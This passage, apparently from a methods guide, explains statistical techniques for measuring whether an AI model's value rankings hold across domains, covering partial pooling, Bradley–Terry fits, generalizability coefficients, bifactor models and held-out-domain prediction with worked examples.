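The shared distribution of deviations also improves the estimates for individual domains. *Partial pooling* draws each domain's scores towards the global scores, more strongly where data are few. If $\sigma^2_{vd}$ is the variance of the domain deviations and $e^2$ is the error variance of a score, then approximately

$$\text{pooled deviation} = \frac{\sigma^2_{vd}}{\sigma^2_{vd} + e^2} \times \text{raw deviation}$$

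Autonomy has a raw score of 0.5 in medicine and a global score of −0.3, so its raw deviation is 0.8. With 20 medical scenarios about autonomy, the error variance is 0.20, and the fraction of the deviation kept is 0.29 / 0.49 = 0.59. The pooled score is −0.3 + 0.59 × 0.8 = 0.17. With 200 scenarios, the error variance is 0.02, the fraction rises to 0.94, and the pooled score is 0.45.

Pooling can change the ranking. In the raw medical scores, autonomy narrowly leads honesty, 0.5 to 0.4. With 20 scenarios per value, pooling puts honesty ahead, 0.44 to 0.17, because such a small lead is weak evidence against an ordering that the other domains support. With 200 scenarios per value, autonomy stays ahead, 0.45 to 0.41. Pooling makes evaluators less likely to report reversals that come from noise, but it will also understate a real reversal in a domain with little data.

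Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used a similar method to combine eight clinicians' opinions on psychiatric questions with no clear answer. Their hierarchical Bradley–Terry model gives each clinician an offset and a slope, which measures how sharply that person separates good answers from bad ones. The model pulls both towards default values. For every question, the hierarchical model ranked the answer its writer preferred among the top three, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it fourth or fifth. Agreement with the question's writer is only a rough test, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also assumes that all the clinicians share one ordering and differ mainly in how decisive they are. A value ranking needs the more flexible version, because the order itself may differ between domains.

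### Why a few domains are not enough

The fraction in the pooling formula depends on the variance between domains, which is hard to estimate from only three domains. Even with error-free scores, the 95% confidence interval for the estimated variance of 0.29 runs from 0.12 to 1.39. In the 20-scenario case, pooling would move autonomy's medical score from 0.5 to about 0 if the variance were 0.12, but only to 0.4 if it were 1.39.

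The global share is just as uncertain. The estimate from three domains is 74%, but if we treat the four values as a sample too, its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 98%, which is compatible with anything from almost no global ordering to an almost perfect one. The interval also assumes that all values vary between domains by similar amounts, which seems doubtful when autonomy accounts for two-thirds of the variation.

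*Analysis of variance* gives an extreme example of the problem. With two groups and plenty of data, we know a lot about those two groups but little about any others. In *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, Gelman adds that the variance between groups is inherently difficult to estimate even with five groups.

Bayesian analysis doesn't remove this difficulty, because it requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of the variance are plausible before seeing the data. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that supposedly neutral priors can lead to different conclusions when there are few groups. In a study of test coaching in eight schools, one popular prior gave a noticeably lower estimate of the differences between schools than a flat prior did, and so pulled the schools' estimates closer together. But a flat prior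 gives no usable answer with one or two groups, and with four or five it may overestimate the variance and pool too little.

For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends a weakly informative prior, which makes implausibly large standard deviations unlikely but otherwise lets the data determine the estimate. For value scores, one could treat standard deviations above about 2 as implausible, since the gap between two values' scores would then routinely differ by 5 or more between domains. Evaluators should report the global share under at least two reasonable priors. If the estimates differ a lot, they need data from more domains.

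An estimate of exactly zero is especially suspect. In the coaching study, the best single estimate of the standard deviation between schools was zero, but the data were also compatible with a standard deviation of 10 or even 20 points on the test. An evaluator who got the same result for domains might report that the global share is 100%, when the study was too small to detect domain effects.

### What a fit that ignores domains estimates

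Many evaluators skip all this and fit one Bradley–Terry model to the choices from every domain. We know what the resulting ranking means from research on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train language models using people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when those choices depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't in the fitted model. Their main examples are who is choosing and what instructions they followed. When an analyst pools dilemmas without a term for the domain, the domain becomes hidden context too.

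They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the items by their average probability of winning against the others, which they call the *Borda count*, after a voting rule. This is because the best-fitting scores reproduce each item's overall win rate, and an item's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the scores and win rates must put the items in the same order. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

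The ranking therefore depends on the mix of domains, even if the AI model's priorities stay the same. For example, a value might win 80% of its comparisons in medicine and 30% in business. If half of the dilemmas come from each domain, it wins 55% overall and ranks above average. If 20% come from medicine and 80% from business, it wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% and ranks below average.

A multilevel model is much less sensitive to the mix of domains. Suppose a value wins against a single other value 80% of the time in medicine and 30% of the time in business. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85, which average 0.27, or a 57% chance of winning. With plenty of data in both domains, the global scores will give about this figure whatever the mix, because each domain counts roughly equally. The pooled figure is still the right forecast for a known mix. If a company expects 20% of its cases to be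 medical and 80% to be business, it should expect the value to win 40% of the time. But the pooled figure shouldn't be reported as a property of the AI model without stating the mix.

Ranking by average win rate amounts to a Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). Suppose that 55% of the dilemmas are medical and the rest are business, and that honesty always wins in the medical ones and always loses in the business ones. Honesty then beats both safety and efficiency 55% of the time. If safety beats efficiency 95% of the time in both domains, its average win rate is 70%, compared with 55% for honesty, so the pooled fit will rank safety first.

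Uneven pairing also makes the pooled ranking harder to interpret. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what would happen when a robot pushed a cube past an obstacle. They used comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what really happened. Some outcomes came up much more often than others. In 107 of 153 situations, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores ranked the outcomes differently from their average win rates. A set of dilemmas in which some value pairs are common and others rare could have the same problem, which is another reason to cross every pair with every domain.

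When the domain labels are missing, evaluators can still look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each item instead of a single number. They tried this on a dataset that combined choices from people told to prefer helpful and honest answers with choices from people told to prefer answers that didn't assist with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels showing which instruction applied to each choice.

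### How many domains a stable ranking needs

*Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, uses variance components to plan a test. Researchers use it to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under other conditions they consider equally acceptable. They run a preliminary study to estimate how much variance each condition contributes, then use those estimates to project the reliability of other designs in a calculation called a *decision study*.

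For a value ranking, we want to distinguish the values from each other, and the domains and scenarios are the conditions that could have been different. With $D$ domains and $N$ scenarios per value in total, the *generalizability coefficient* is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_v}{\sigma^2_v + \sigma^2_{vd}/D + \sigma^2_s/N}$$

where $\sigma^2_v$ is the variance of the global ordering and $\sigma^2_s$ is the scenario noise. The coefficient is roughly the correlation we would expect between the global scores from two tests of the same size that use different domains. With one domain and unlimited scenarios, it equals the global share.

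The table uses the components from the four-value example, 0.83 and 0.29, and the scenario noise from before.

| Domains | Unlimited scenarios | 20 scenarios per value in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A coefficient of 0.8 is a common minimum. A test in one domain can't reach it, however many scenarios it includes, but three domains with 20 scenarios each are enough. Reaching 0.9 with 20 scenarios per domain takes six domains. Spreading the same number of scenarios over more domains also raises the coefficient. With 140 scenarios per value, the coefficient is 0.73 in a single domain and 0.92 across seven.

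Anand found the same kind of ceiling when AI judges grade other AI systems. With a single judge, adding questions to the test doesn't remove that judge's particular biases from the grades. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.60 across a panel of nine judges and just under 0.80 across the six most current ones. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared two systems directly instead of grading each one. That is encouraging for tests based on paired choices, but it shows only that the judges largely agreed about which systems were better, and a model's value priorities could still differ between domains.

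A high coefficient doesn't guarantee that the test will rank neighbouring values correctly. In the example, safety leads honesty by 0.5 globally. With seven domains and 20 scenarios per value in each, the coefficient is 0.92, but there is about a 9% chance that the test would rank honesty above safety.

These projections also depend on the accuracy of the variance estimates. If the example's estimates were exactly right, four domains would be enough to reach 0.9 with unlimited scenarios. But those estimates come from only three domains, so the 95% interval for the number needed runs from 1 to 58. A small pilot can therefore show that more domains are needed, but not precisely how many.

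### Variance components in tests of language models

Kishore's tutorial shows the full calculation for AI models grading written requests by learners of English. The data are simulated, so the component sizes are not evidence about real AI models. Differences between the learners' responses account for 67.5% of the variance. The largest source of error, at 9.5%, is disagreement between AI models about which responses are better. Changes in the ranking of responses when the prompt is reworded contribute 3.2%, and variation between runs combined with unexplained error contributes 6.7%.

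Kishore also shows that the coefficient depends on the intended claim. With four prompts and three AI models, it is 0.93 for a claim that generalises to other capable AI models and 0.98 for a claim about those three alone. Similarly, a value ranking will always look more reliable if the evaluator claims only that it holds in the domains tested.

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Kishore built a bias towards longer responses into the simulated AI grades, and the bias raised the variance that counted as real differences between responses. None of the reliability calculations detected it. A preference for inaction could inflate the global share in the same way.

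In the safety benchmark Messing analysed, the choice of judge and its interactions with the items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%. Evaluators of value priorities could compare adding domains with adding scenarios in the same way.

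*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) has the closest parallel to the global share, although it measured accuracy, not values. It tested seven open-weight AI models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages, and used a multilevel model to separate overall differences between the AI models from differences that appeared only on particular benchmarks or in particular languages.

| Source of variance | Understanding tasks | Reasoning tasks |
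|---|---|---|
| AI model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| AI model × benchmark | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| AI model × language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Unexplained noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

*The remaining variance comes from components not listed here. The largest, with 12.1% on reasoning tasks, is differences between AI models in how much their accuracy depends on how finely they split words into pieces.*

If we consider only the first two rows, general ability accounts for 83% of the variance on understanding tasks and 22% on reasoning tasks. An AI model that did well on one knowledge test usually did well on the next, but success in mathematics only weakly predicted success in common-sense reasoning. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average score for reasoning is misleading. The percentages are rough because they come from only seven AI models, but the contrast between the two kinds of task is large.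 Likewise, a global share measured on one kind of dilemma might not hold for another.

*DEPART* also suggests a way to explain domain effects after measuring them. Accuracy on understanding tasks initially varied between languages with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. Adding features such as script, language family and the amount of available text reduced this to 3.5 points, so the features explained 79% of the variance between languages. An evaluator could add each scenario's stakes to a value model and see how much the variance of the domain deviations shrinks. If it falls from 0.29 to 0.05, most of what looked like an effect of subject area was probably an effect of stakes. However, seven domains could support only one or two features that vary between domains, whereas Uppadhyay and colleagues had 63 languages.

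## Using bifactor models to compare many AI models at once

A multilevel model estimates how much of one AI model's value ranking is the same in every domain. Evaluators who have tested dozens of AI models can also ask whether the differences *between* them hold across domains, for example whether the AI models that favour safety most strongly in medicine also do so in business. Psychologists ask this kind of question about people, and one of their standard tools is the *bifactor model*, in which every indicator reflects one general factor and one factor specific to its domain.

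An *indicator* is any score that the evaluator has for every AI model. Suppose the evaluator writes nine sets of dilemmas that pit safety against autonomy, with three sets each in medicine, business and personal advice. An AI model's log-odds of choosing safety in one set is one indicator. For AI model $m$ and indicator $k$ in domain $d$, the bifactor model is

$$x_{mk} = \nu_k + \lambda_k G_m + \gamma_k S_{md} + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

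Here the general factor $G_m$ is how much more this AI model favours safety than other AI models do, across all domains. The domain factor $S_{md}$ is how much more it favours safety in one domain only. The loadings $\lambda_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are how strongly the two factors affect the indicator, $\nu_k$ is the indicator's average over all AI models, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is noise.

A bifactor model assumes that its factors are uncorrelated, so each indicator's variance splits into a general part, a domain part and noise. This assumption may be false. *AI Cartography* (2026), which specifies a bifactor model for AI benchmarks, describes it as unlikely to hold for capabilities.

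### Why a shared ordering disappears

Factor analysis starts from correlations between indicators, and calculating a correlation involves subtracting each indicator's average. Anything that all AI models have in common is therefore absorbed into $\nu_k$ and does not affect the correlations.

A weak general factor doesn't show that a global ordering is absent. Suppose that 100 AI models all favour safety over autonomy in every domain, with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. If the true differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.1 and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between two domains would be only about 0.04. The general factor would then explain almost none of the variance, even though every model has the same priority in every domain.

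A factor analysis can't use a question that every AI model answers the same way. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, removed 32 questionnaire items for this reason: all the AI models with usable data had given the same answer. Thirty of those items came from a questionnaire that only two AI models had completed. If every AI model refuses to trade safety for efficiency, the analysis has to leave out the dilemmas that show this most clearly.

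A strong general factor is evidence only of differential consistency, meaning that the AI models that favor safety more than others in one domain also do so in other domains. Individual models can still change their priorities between domains. For example, if every AI model's log-odds of choosing safety over autonomy were 2 higher in business than in medicine, the log-odds in the two domains would correlate perfectly. Yet a model with log-odds of −1 in medicine would have log-odds of 1 in business, so it would usually choose autonomy in medicine and safety in business.

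### The higher-order alternative

In a *higher-order model*, the general factor affects the indicators only through the domains. Each AI model has a tendency to favour safety in each domain, $F_{md}$, and these tendencies partly depend on the general factor:

$$F_{md} = \beta_d G_m + \zeta_{md}, \qquad x_{mk} = \nu_k + \ell_k F_{md} + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

The term $\zeta_{md}$ is the part of the domain tendency that the general factor doesn't explain. If we substitute the first equation into the second and give every factor a variance of 1, the indicator's general loading is $\ell_k \beta_d$ and its domain loading is $\ell_k\sqrt{1-\beta_d^2}$. Their ratio is the same for every indicator in a domain because $\ell_k$ cancels out. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) explains that this *proportionality constraint* distinguishes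 the two models. The higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model, which doesn't require the constraint.

Under the constraint, the medical factor is whatever remains of an AI model's medical tendency after subtracting the general one. Without it, as Kan and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to interpret the domain factors. For example, two sets of medical dilemmas could have the same general loading, but one could have a large domain loading and the other almost none. The "medical" factor would then mostly describe the first set, and might reflect something peculiar to its stories.

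### Calculating the standard indices

Suppose all nine indicators have a variance of 1, a general loading of 0.6 and a domain loading of 0.4. The general factor then accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of each indicator's variance and the domain factor for 0.4² = 0.16, which leaves 0.48 for noise. Summing indicators reduces the share of noise, because loadings on the same factor add up before we square them, while the variances of independent noise simply add. In the sum of three indicators from one domain, the general factor contributes (3 × 0.6)² = 3.24 to the variance and noise contributes 3 × 0.48 = 1.44.

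| Source of variance | One indicator | Domain subscore (3 indicators) | Total score (9 indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 0.36 | 3.24 | 29.16 |
| Domain factors | 0.16 | 1.44 | 4.32 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 1.44 | 4.32 |
| Total | 1.00 | 6.12 | 37.80 |

*Explained common variance* (ECV) is the general factor's share of the variance that the factors explain, which excludes noise. Here it is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69.

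*Omega hierarchical* is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. Here it is 29.16 / 37.80 = 0.77, so about 77% of the variation in AI models' total scores for favouring safety reflects their general tendency to favour it.

The same calculation shows whether a separate score for each domain is worth reporting. About 24% (1.44 / 6.12) of the variance in the medical subscore is specific to medicine. The general factor contributes 53%, and noise contributes as much as the domain. An AI model with a high medical subscore therefore probably has a high general score, and the subscore alone is weak evidence of anything specific to medicine.

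Researchers often treat a scale as essentially one-dimensional if omega hierarchical is at least 0.80 and ECV is at least 0.70. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses these thresholds but calls them heuristics rather than decision rules. The example narrowly misses both. Adding four more domains with the same loadings would raise omega hierarchical to 0.89, above its threshold, but leave ECV at 0.69. Omega hierarchical therefore shows how well a particular total score works, and it can be high even when domain effects are substantial.

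These indices resemble the global share, but they describe differences between AI models, so a bank can't use an ECV of 0.69 to judge how consistent any one AI model is.

### Why a better fit is weak evidence

The example satisfies the proportionality constraint exactly, with $\ell_k = 0.72$ and $\beta_d = 0.83$, so a higher-order model would describe it just as well. With real data, analysts usually choose between the two models by comparing fit, and the bifactor model nearly always fits better. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) covers 166 comparisons based on mental tests taken by 1.7 million people. The bifactor model fitted better in more than 90% of them, with a median advantage of 0.076 on the comparative fit index.

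The bifactor model inevitably has some advantage in fit over the higher-order model because it has more free parameters. With nine indicators in three domains, it has 18 loadings and the higher-order model has 12. Fit indices are supposed to correct for this, but they don't always correct enough. Cucina and Byle describe a simulation in which the data came from the higher-order model, yet the indices favoured the bifactor model 64% to 83% of the time.

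They argue that a win rate above 90% is more than this bias would produce. This argument isn't very convincing, because the simulated data were unusually clean. In real tests, two questions may have similar wording, or one question may measure two abilities, and the more flexible model can fit these small complications. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, included such complications when they simulated psychiatric data from a model with correlated factors and no general factor. More often than not, the fit indices failed to identify the correct model. Greene, Eaton and colleagues also reviewed 56 published comparisons, and in 95% of them researchers had declared the bifactor model superior.

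Kan and colleagues disagree about the cause. They simulated 3,000 datasets and found no evidence that the indices themselves are biased. They think the mistake is using indices of approximate fit to rank competing models. They also found support for a third possibility, a *network* in which abilities influence each other directly. A bifactor model can summarise such a network well without being true. Similarly, if training an AI model to be more cautious in medicine also made it somewhat more cautious in business, caution in the two domains would correlate even if no general priority for safety caused it.

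Good fit alone can't establish that a general factor exists. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* (Dunn and McCray, 2020) recommends treating factor models as tools for gathering evidence and weighing their results against theory and the purpose of the test. *Evaluating bifactor models* recommends calculating indices such as omega instead of relying on fit. This is good advice, but a false bifactor model can also produce excellent values on these indices, especially when the respondents are related.

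### How many independent AI models there are

Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, analysed mathematics and science scores from 8,074 American students in 211 schools. Mathematics and science were separate factors among students in the same school, but between schools they were practically the same factor, with a correlation of 0.99. When Strauss and Preacher ignored which school each student attended, a bifactor model fitted almost perfectly, with an omega hierarchical of 0.93 and an ECV of 0.88. An analyst would have reported a strong general ability in individual students, although much of it was a difference between schools. Adjusting the standard errors for schools, a common precaution, didn't prevent this.

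AI models also come in families, because developers release several sizes of the same model and other people publish modified versions. If one developer trains its whole family to be cautious, the general factor may largely describe differences between developers. A multilevel factor model can separate differences between families from differences within them, as Strauss and Preacher recommend for schools, but it requires many families.

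A rough formula shows how much information related AI models provide. If $n$ AI models come in families of size $k$, and members of a family correlate at $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 variants of each of five base models, and the scores of variants of the same base model have a correlation of 0.8. The 100 variants then provide about as much information as 6 independent models, which is far too few for a factor analysis.

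It is even clearer that repeated runs of one AI model aren't separate respondents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave a questionnaire to 25 AI models 30 times each, then weighted the 750 sets of answers so that each AI model counted once, for an effective sample size of 25. Having one AI model play 100 characters doesn't produce 100 respondents either. The differences between the characters show how that AI model portrays people, and may have nothing to do with how AI models differ.

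Even 25 independent AI models are too few to estimate correlations between indicators precisely. In the nine-indicator example, indicators from different domains correlate at 0.36 and indicators from the same domain at 0.52. With 25 AI models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.36 runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which includes both zero and 0.52. With 200, it runs from 0.23 to 0.48, which excludes both.

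Researchers who study AI abilities have the same problem. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed the answers of 29 AI models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the answers. But 29 models were too few for a confirmatory factor analysis or for testing measurement invariance across model families. A simulation suggested that the study would probably have detected subject factors that correlated at 0.8 or less, but could have missed subtler differences between subjects.

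Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that there aren't enough AI models to estimate a parameter for every question in a large benchmark, and so uses the average score on each benchmark as a single indicator. The same approach works for values if we average over sets of dilemmas, which is why the example has nine indicators instead of hundreds of separate dilemmas. Averaging reduces the number of parameters, but it doesn't make related AI models independent.

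### Scores that have to sum to zero

Using each AI model's Bradley–Terry scores for all its values as the indicators would distort the correlations between respondents' scores. The scores sum to zero within each domain, so an AI model can't score high on every value. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*.

The size of the distortion is easy to work out. If $K$ values have equal variances and their scores always sum to zero, the average correlation between them has to be

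$$\bar{r} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With four values this is −0.33, and with ten it is −0.11. A factor analysis may then make safety and autonomy look like opposites when part of the opposition comes from the scoring. The last score can also be calculated exactly from the others, so standard estimation methods fail unless the analyst drops a value. The loadings then depend on which value is dropped.

Using gaps between scores avoids the constraint but can create the reverse problem. Suppose safety, autonomy and honesty vary independently across AI models and by the same amount. The gap between safety and autonomy will still correlate at 0.5 with the gap between safety and honesty, because both contain the safety score. An analysis that included both gaps would show a general factor even though the three priorities were unrelated. In the nine-indicator example, every indicator uses the same pair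 of values, so any correlation between domains must have another cause.

*Thurstonian item response models* are the usual remedy when an analysis has to include many values. They extend the Thurstonian model of choice, described earlier, to many respondents. Instead of calculating scores first and correlating them afterwards, the analyst fits the choices directly:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{ij} + \lambda_i \eta_{im} - \lambda_j \eta_{jm}}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_j^2}}\right)$$

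Each AI model $m$ has an underlying level $\eta_{im}$ for every value, and these levels don't have to sum to a fixed total. The term $\tau_{ij}$ represents how attractive the two options are to AI models in general, and $\psi_i^2$ and $\psi_j^2$ represent the noise in each option. The analyst can then put a bifactor or higher-order structure on the levels.

This works only if the options differ enough in how strongly they reflect their values. If all the loadings $\lambda$ are equal, adding 1 to every $\eta$ changes no prediction, so the absolute levels still can't be determined. Psychologists avoid this problem by pairing positive statements with negative ones, such as "I keep promises" with "I lose my temper". That is harder to do with dilemmas, because both options have to be defensible. For most evaluators, analysing one pair of values at a time is probably safer.

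### What the general factors found so far seem to measure

Even if an evaluator has enough independent AI models, avoids ipsative scores and finds a strong general factor, that factor could reflect something other than a value priority, such as capability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which the figure was 65.6%. If more capable AI models are better at noticing a hidden danger in a dilemma, they will choose safety more often in every domain without valuing it more. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the general factor with scores on ordinary ability tests.

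Another candidate is a tendency to give answers that people approve of. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, calls one version of this problem *factorial collapse*. AI models agree with nearly every statement that sounds good, so the analysis finds one general factor instead of several distinct traits.

To look for a shared factor, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 AI models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects including personality, emotion, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance between AI models in those scores, and the next largest explained 12.0%. Their analysis addresses the same question as a bifactor analysis, whether one dimension is common to many tests, but uses a different method.

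To help interpret the component, three psychology interns rated about 300 questionnaire items on six properties without seeing the AI models' answers. AI models at one end of the component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. In a regression with all six properties, the coefficients were 0.23 for inner experience and −0.41 for social desirability. The six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation between items, which leaves much of the component unexplained. But it doesn't look like any trait the questionnaires were designed to measure. A researcher who saw only the values questionnaire could easily have interpreted the same differences as differences in values.

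*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reached a stronger conclusion with a simple test. Its questionnaire, like those Sühr and colleagues used, contains items that point in opposite directions, such as worrying about things and keeping one's cool. Average agreement with the two kinds of item should therefore correlate negatively across respondents. If some respondents tend to agree with everything, or to pick high numbers, the correlation will be positive. More precisely, the covariance between the two averages equals the variance of the response bias minus the variance of the trait.

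Across the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for 56 AI models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between AI models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five of the AI models each gave the same answer to all 300 items, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

Most of the 56 were open-weight AI models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary ones were less biased, so the problem may be smaller in the most capable systems today. Forced choices also prevent an AI model from agreeing with everything, but it can still favour a position or a label. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the AI models' preferences.

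Evaluators can adapt this test to check for the preference for inaction discussed earlier. If the safe option means doing nothing in half of the dilemmas and requires action in the rest, an AI model's log-odds of choosing safety are its preference for safety *plus* its preference for inaction in the first half, and the preference for safety *minus* the preference for inaction in the second. If the two preferences are unrelated, the covariance between the halves is

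$$\text{Cov} = \sigma^2_{\text{safety}} - \sigma^2_{\text{inaction}}$$

A positive result means that AI models differ more in how much they favour safety than in how much they favour inaction, and a negative result means the opposite. The two halves also give estimates of both preferences for each AI model. If the log-odds of choosing the safe option are 2.0 in the half where it means doing nothing and 0.4 in the half where it means acting, the preference for safety is their average, 1.2, and the preference for inaction is half their difference, 0.8. If the safe option always meant doing nothing, a bifactor model would combine the two preferences in one general factor, which would inflate its omega.

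Even a well-constructed factor may not predict behaviour. Contreras suspected that human questionnaires were wrong for AI models, and wrote 300 new items about things AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 AI models from 17 developers produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were very reliable by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 each, and separate halves of the runs gave almost identical factors. Leaving out one developer at a time also changed little, except that the verbosity factor became unstable without OpenAI's four AI models.

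Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The average correlation between the AI models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though its interval also included zero. It was −0.14 for guardedness, the quality that people rated most consistently. Human ratings agreed much better with ratings by other AI models, at 0.51 on average, so the raters were detecting real differences in behaviour.

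The questionnaire also included short scenarios in which the 25 AI models picked one of four options. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the self-descriptions (average correlation −0.07), although both were meant to measure the same tendencies. A general factor based on choices might do better than one based on self-descriptions, because choosing in a dilemma is closer to behaviour. But given this mismatch, an evaluator who finds a general factor for safety in two-option dilemmas should check whether the AI models that score high on it also give safer advice when they aren't given a list of options.

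## Predicting choices in a domain left out of the fit

Factor models need data from dozens of AI models, but an evaluator with only one can still check whether its value ranking carries over to a new subject area. The evaluator fits the ranking on some domains and uses it to predict the model's choices in a domain left out of the fit. This *held-out-domain prediction* is probably the most useful test for a company choosing a model, because it measures how wrong the company would be if it relied on results from other domains. It doesn't need an anchor, but a bias that affects every domain, such as the preference for inaction discussed earlier, can also produce a good result.

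### The procedure

Suppose the left-out domain is medicine.

1. Set aside every medical scenario and divide them into two halves.
2. Fit one ranking on all the other domains.
3. Fit a second ranking on the first half of the medical scenarios.
4. Use both rankings to predict the model's choices in the second half, and compare them with guessing, which means predicting 50% for every choice.
5. Swap the halves and repeat, then do the same for each of the other domains.

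The second ranking, fitted to the held-out domain itself, is needed because some choices are hard to predict from any ranking. If a model's medical choices are close to coin tosses, a ranking fitted to business choices can't predict them much better than guessing, even if the model's priorities are identical in both domains. Comparing its error with that of a ranking fitted to medical choices shows how much of the error comes from the change of domain.

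All copies of a scenario have to stay in the same half, including repeated runs, paraphrases and versions with the options swapped. Otherwise the second ranking would be tested on choices that had, in effect, already been used to fit it.

### Scoring direction and probability

The simplest score is how often the ranking predicts the right *direction*, meaning which of two values the model chooses more often. This score ignores confidence, so a prediction that the model will choose safety over autonomy 87% of the time counts as correct even if the true rate is 52.5%, an error of 34.5 percentage points.

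*Log loss* also takes confidence into account. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the ranking gave to the choice the model made, so lower is better. If the ranking predicts an 87% chance of safety, the loss is 0.14 when the model chooses safety and 2.04 when it chooses autonomy. Giving each option a 50% chance always results in a loss of 0.693. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) uses the same loss to judge rankings of AI models because it tests both the order and the predicted confidence. Reporting direction separately is still useful, since a few overconfident predictions can dominate the average loss.

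The *transfer share* puts the three losses together:

$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{L_{\text{guess}} - L_{\text{other}}}{L_{\text{guess}} - L_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{other}}$ is the average loss of the ranking from the other domains, and $L_{\text{own}}$ is the average loss of the left-out domain's own ranking. A share of 100% means the two rankings predict equally well. A share of 0% means the ranking from the other domains is no better than guessing, and a negative share means it is worse.

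Economists judge their theories with a formula of the same form as the transfer share. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) measures how much of the predictable variation in people's choices a theory captures. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) defines a theory's *completeness* as the fraction by which it closes the gap between a naive prediction and the best achievable one. The transfer share replaces the best achievable prediction with the domain's own ranking, which may predict poorly. If a model's choices form cycles, both the transferred ranking and the domain's own could do little better than guessing, and the share could still be near 100%. Evaluators should therefore report the three losses as well as the share.

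### Predicting medicine and advice in the four-value example

We treat the scores in the four-value example as error-free and give the six value pairs equal weight. The business and advice scores average 1.2 for safety, 0.55 for honesty, −0.7 for autonomy and −1.05 for efficiency. The table compares the predictions from these averages with the model's actual choices in medicine. Each loss is an expected loss, averaged over the two possible outcomes and weighted by how often the model produces each one.

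| Pair | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Loss, other domains | Loss, own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over honesty | 66% | 55% | 0.713 | 0.688 |
| Safety over autonomy | 87% | 52.5% | 1.042 | 0.692 |
| Safety over efficiency | 90% | 89% | 0.346 | 0.345 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 78% | 47.5% | 0.908 | 0.692 |
| Honesty over efficiency | 83% | 87% | 0.392 | 0.387 |
| Autonomy over efficiency | 59% | 88% | 0.575 | 0.365 |
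| Average | | | 0.663 | 0.528 |

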